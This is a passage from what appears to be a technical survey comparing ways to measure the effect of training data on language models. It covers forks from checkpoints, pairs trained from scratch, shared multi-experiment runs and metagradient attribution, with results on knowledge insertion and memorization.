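In another experiment, models trained on one taxonomy and then on a second that grouped the same creatures differently. They gradually lost the first grouping, but learned the second less well than models that went directly to it from the same checkpoint. Using invented facts prevents earlier training from affecting a fork's results only if those facts are unrelated to what the model already knows.

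The models that learned both taxonomies had also trained longer. Giving the comparison models an earlier taxonomy with unrelated names would show how much of the loss came from the conflict itself. The conflict was easier to overcome in a prompt, where a few examples of a new grouping overrode the one that Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B had learned in training.

#### Larger models generalized less

Larger models generally had a smaller induction advantage, both across Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and from OLMo 2 1B to 7B. The larger Pythia models also memorized the stated facts faster. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a model has less need to group the creatures if it can quickly store each fact separately.

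The models in this comparison each kept the learning rate of their original run. Larger models usually have lower rates, so the learning rate may account for some of the trend. Whatever the cause, a fork of a small model can be a poor guide to how a larger model would generalize, even when both train on identical text.

### A simple setup and a faithful restart

Many experiments continue training from a finished model with a new learning-rate schedule and smaller batches, which is easier than restoring the original run. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ways to teach a model the contents of 36 new computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports, and checked whether their main result depended on this simplification.

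The researchers repeated each document in one condition and mixed it with nine paraphrases in another. They also tried "auxiliary views", which explain the same content as a blog post, a textbook chapter or a set of questions and answers. Every condition had the same number of tokens about the documents. The researchers inserted some of this text at each of 100 training steps, then tested the model on facts stated in the documents and on inferences from them.

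In the simple setup, with 256 sequences per batch, auxiliary views worked better than paraphrases. For OLMo 2 7B, factual multiple-choice accuracy peaked at 39.8% with the views and 37.7% with paraphrases alone.

For the faithful version, the researchers restarted OLMo 2 7B from step 925,000 with its optimizer state, the original data stream and schedule, and batches of 1,024 sequences. The table gives the results after 100 steps. Each log-probability covers the whole word or phrase missing from the end of a sentence.

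| Inserted text | Facts, log-probability | Facts, multiple choice | Inferences, log-probability | Inferences, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | −16.30 | 34.3% | −14.79 | 41.3% |
| Original documents | −10.00 | 37.2% | −12.85 | 42.1% |
| Documents and paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | −12.53 | 41.7% |
| Documents, paraphrases and auxiliary views | −9.56 | 40.3% | −10.82 | 49.2% |
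| Auxiliary views only | −11.99 | 42.3% | −10.62 | 50.9% |

Adding auxiliary views still improved all four scores, and the gain on the factual questions was slightly larger than in the simple setup. The inference results are less precise because that test had only 322 multiple-choice questions, and the researchers do not report repeating the runs.

Paraphrasing helped in smaller tests but gave no consistent improvement in the faithful restart. In the tests with 64 sequences per batch, the 7B model began to overfit after about 20 exposures to the original documents, but with paraphrases it kept improving until about 40. This advantage shrank with larger batches. Lee, Huang and colleagues think large batches prevent this overfitting because they mix in more ordinary text. A researcher relying on the small-batch tests would have expected paraphrasing to help in the original training run too.

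In the simple setup, the researchers tried peak learning rates of 0.00002, 0.00004 and 0.00008, and the advantage of the views grew with the rate. Step 925,000 is 99.6% of the way through OLMo 2 7B's first stage, when the original rate is near its lowest, so the same text might have had a larger effect earlier.

Even the faithful version differed greatly from ordinary pretraining. The inserted text was about 0.4 million tokens per step, roughly 10% of a batch at the original size and 39% in the simple setup. The researchers also tested the model immediately after the last insertion, so they did not measure forgetting. They acknowledge that 100 steps from a late checkpoint are not the same as pretraining from scratch.

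### Pairs trained from scratch

Training both models from scratch answers the second question directly. The largest example with inserted text is the Hubble suite by Wei and colleagues, who chose at random how many copies of each text to insert. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the 100-billion-token dataset and 0.016% of the 500-billion-token one, so they barely changed the rest of the training data.

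Models trained on the larger dataset memorized the inserted texts less, even though the number of copies was the same. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. A short fork would be a poor way to study dilution, because the effect depends on how much other text the model trains on over the whole run.

Their timing experiments come close to comparing a late fork with training from scratch. A model that saw the inserted texts only in the last quarter of the run retained more of them than one that saw them throughout. A fork from the standard model at 75% would train in the same way, so this is the clearest evidence that a late insertion can overstate the memorization that the same number of copies would cause if spread over the whole run. The late model also saw the copies about four times as densely, so timing and concentration both contributed.

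Training one Hubble model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. Wei and colleagues trained six such models to study the timing of insertions, using 600 billion tokens in total. Four of the models had no insertions for the first 25%, 50% or 75% of training, so they could have branched from the standard model and still addressed the same question. This would have reduced the total to 400 billion tokens.

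### Many experiments in one run

Researchers can also divide the compute for a full run among several experiments. *Train Once, Answer All* describes ten experiments in one run of OLMo 2 1B over 210 billion tokens. Together, the experiments changed 1.8% of the training text. The run took about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ per experiment, which is close to the compute needed to fork Pythia 1.4B and train the fork on the last 21 billion tokens.

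Researchers can use a shared run to study questions about the whole of training. In one experiment, a program checked every 1,000 steps how well the model had learned some invented facts, then adjusted how often they appeared. By the end, the model gave the answers an average likelihood of 0.05, below the target of 0.08, and answered 25% of the questions correctly. A late fork could not show how much repetition the model needed to reach that level over a full run.

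One experiment could change the result of another. To check for this, the researchers made a short fork for each of the ten experiments, replaced about 1% of its training text with that experiment's data, and measured all ten outcomes in each fork. They first tried the method on ordinary benchmarks, where training on answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant interactions among their own ten experiments.

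These short forks can miss an interaction that takes a long time to develop, and the researchers considered the test unsuitable for their experiment on verbatim memorization. But five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five reached conclusions similar to the originals. Accuracy on 10,000 unrelated questions was also 55.15%, close to the baseline's 55.51%. Hubble adds support, since models with only one kind of inserted text gave the same results for that kind as the model with every kind.

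Sharing a run works best when each change is small and affects a different behaviour. Removing a third of the data for one experiment would probably affect all the others.

### Estimating removals with gradients

It is also possible to predict the effect of removing a text without training another model. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give every training text a weight $w_i$, which is 1 if the text is in the training data and 0 if it is not. Let $f(w)$ be the trained model's loss on a test question. The estimated effect of removing a set of texts $S$ is

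$$\Delta f\approx-\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

If two texts have derivatives of −0.003 and 0.001, removing both should raise the loss by 0.002. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) calls the full list of derivatives a metagradient, because it is a gradient through the entire training procedure. Once researchers have calculated the metagradient for one test question, they can use it to predict how removing any set of texts would affect the loss on that question.

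The influence functions described earlier assume that training has reached a minimum. MAGIC instead follows the updates that took place, with the initial weights and data order fixed. It therefore estimates how this particular model would have differed if its training data had changed, whereas most earlier methods predict the average result across newly trained models. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets from the data used to fine-tune Gemma 2B, a small language model, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.97.

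Pretraining from scratch proved much harder. In the arithmetic study by Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, the metagradient for a full run of 30,518 steps grew by 0.4–0.5% at each step. This compounded to a factor of at least 10⁵² over the whole run, which is too large for 32-bit floating-point numbers, so 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the growth gave usable numbers but poor predictions, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs.

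The method worked well over short stretches of training. The researchers tested its predictions on a 152-million-parameter model by retraining from the checkpoint at the start of each of four 100-step windows. The correlation between the predictions and the retraining results was at least 0.86 in every window and at least 0.99 in three of them. Accurate predictions therefore match the result of a short fork and have the same limits as one.

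Rankings of individual passages also did not carry over to other runs. When the researchers changed the seed, batch size or optimizer, the correlation between rankings was never above 0.09. Broader patterns did carry over, such as which kinds of arithmetic text had the strongest effects.

| Method | Question answered | Example of compute | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short fork | What a change does from this point on | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations for 100 steps of OLMo 2 7B | Early text stays the same |
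| Pair from scratch | What the model would be like with different data throughout | 1.2 × 10²¹ for two 1B Hubble models | Expensive to repeat |
| Shared run | What several small changes do over a full run | 1.9 × 10²¹ for ten experiments, plus a baseline | Changes may interact |
| Metagradient | What removing texts would do to one particular run | An extra pass back through training for each test question | Unreliable over long pretraining windows |

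### Conditions for using a fork instead

A short fork is a reasonable approximation to training from scratch under some conditions, but the evidence for them is uneven:

- The changed text would first appear after the branch point anyway. This needs no test, provided that the fork continues to the step the question is about.
- The model has seen little related text before the branch point. This is mostly argued. The conflicting taxonomies show that related text can matter, but not how much is too much.
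- The fork keeps the original batch size, optimizer state and learning-rate schedule. Lee, Huang and colleagues tested the effect of these settings in one 100-step experiment, where one conclusion survived the change of setup and another did not. Matching them makes a fork faithful to its own stretch of training, and says nothing about earlier stretches.
- The fork continues through annealing, or the behaviour does not fade. Tests of memorization show that effects can shrink greatly after an insertion. For other behaviours, such as bias or reasoning, this condition is only argued.
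- The change is a small share of the text and no denser than it would be in a full run. The shared runs support the first part, since small changes left general performance almost intact. Hubble's last-quarter model suggests that density matters, but no experiment has separated it from timing.
- The question is about direction or order, not exact size. Sobotka and colleagues tested this for batch size, which changed the size of their results but not the pattern.

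Researchers could test several of these conditions together on a small model by making the same edit from branch points at 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of training and running every fork to the end. The edited text would make up the same share of the training data after each branch point. The four forks would take 2.5 times as much compute as one full run. If the forks from 25% and 0% showed similar effects, a fork from 25% could replace training from scratch in similar experiments.
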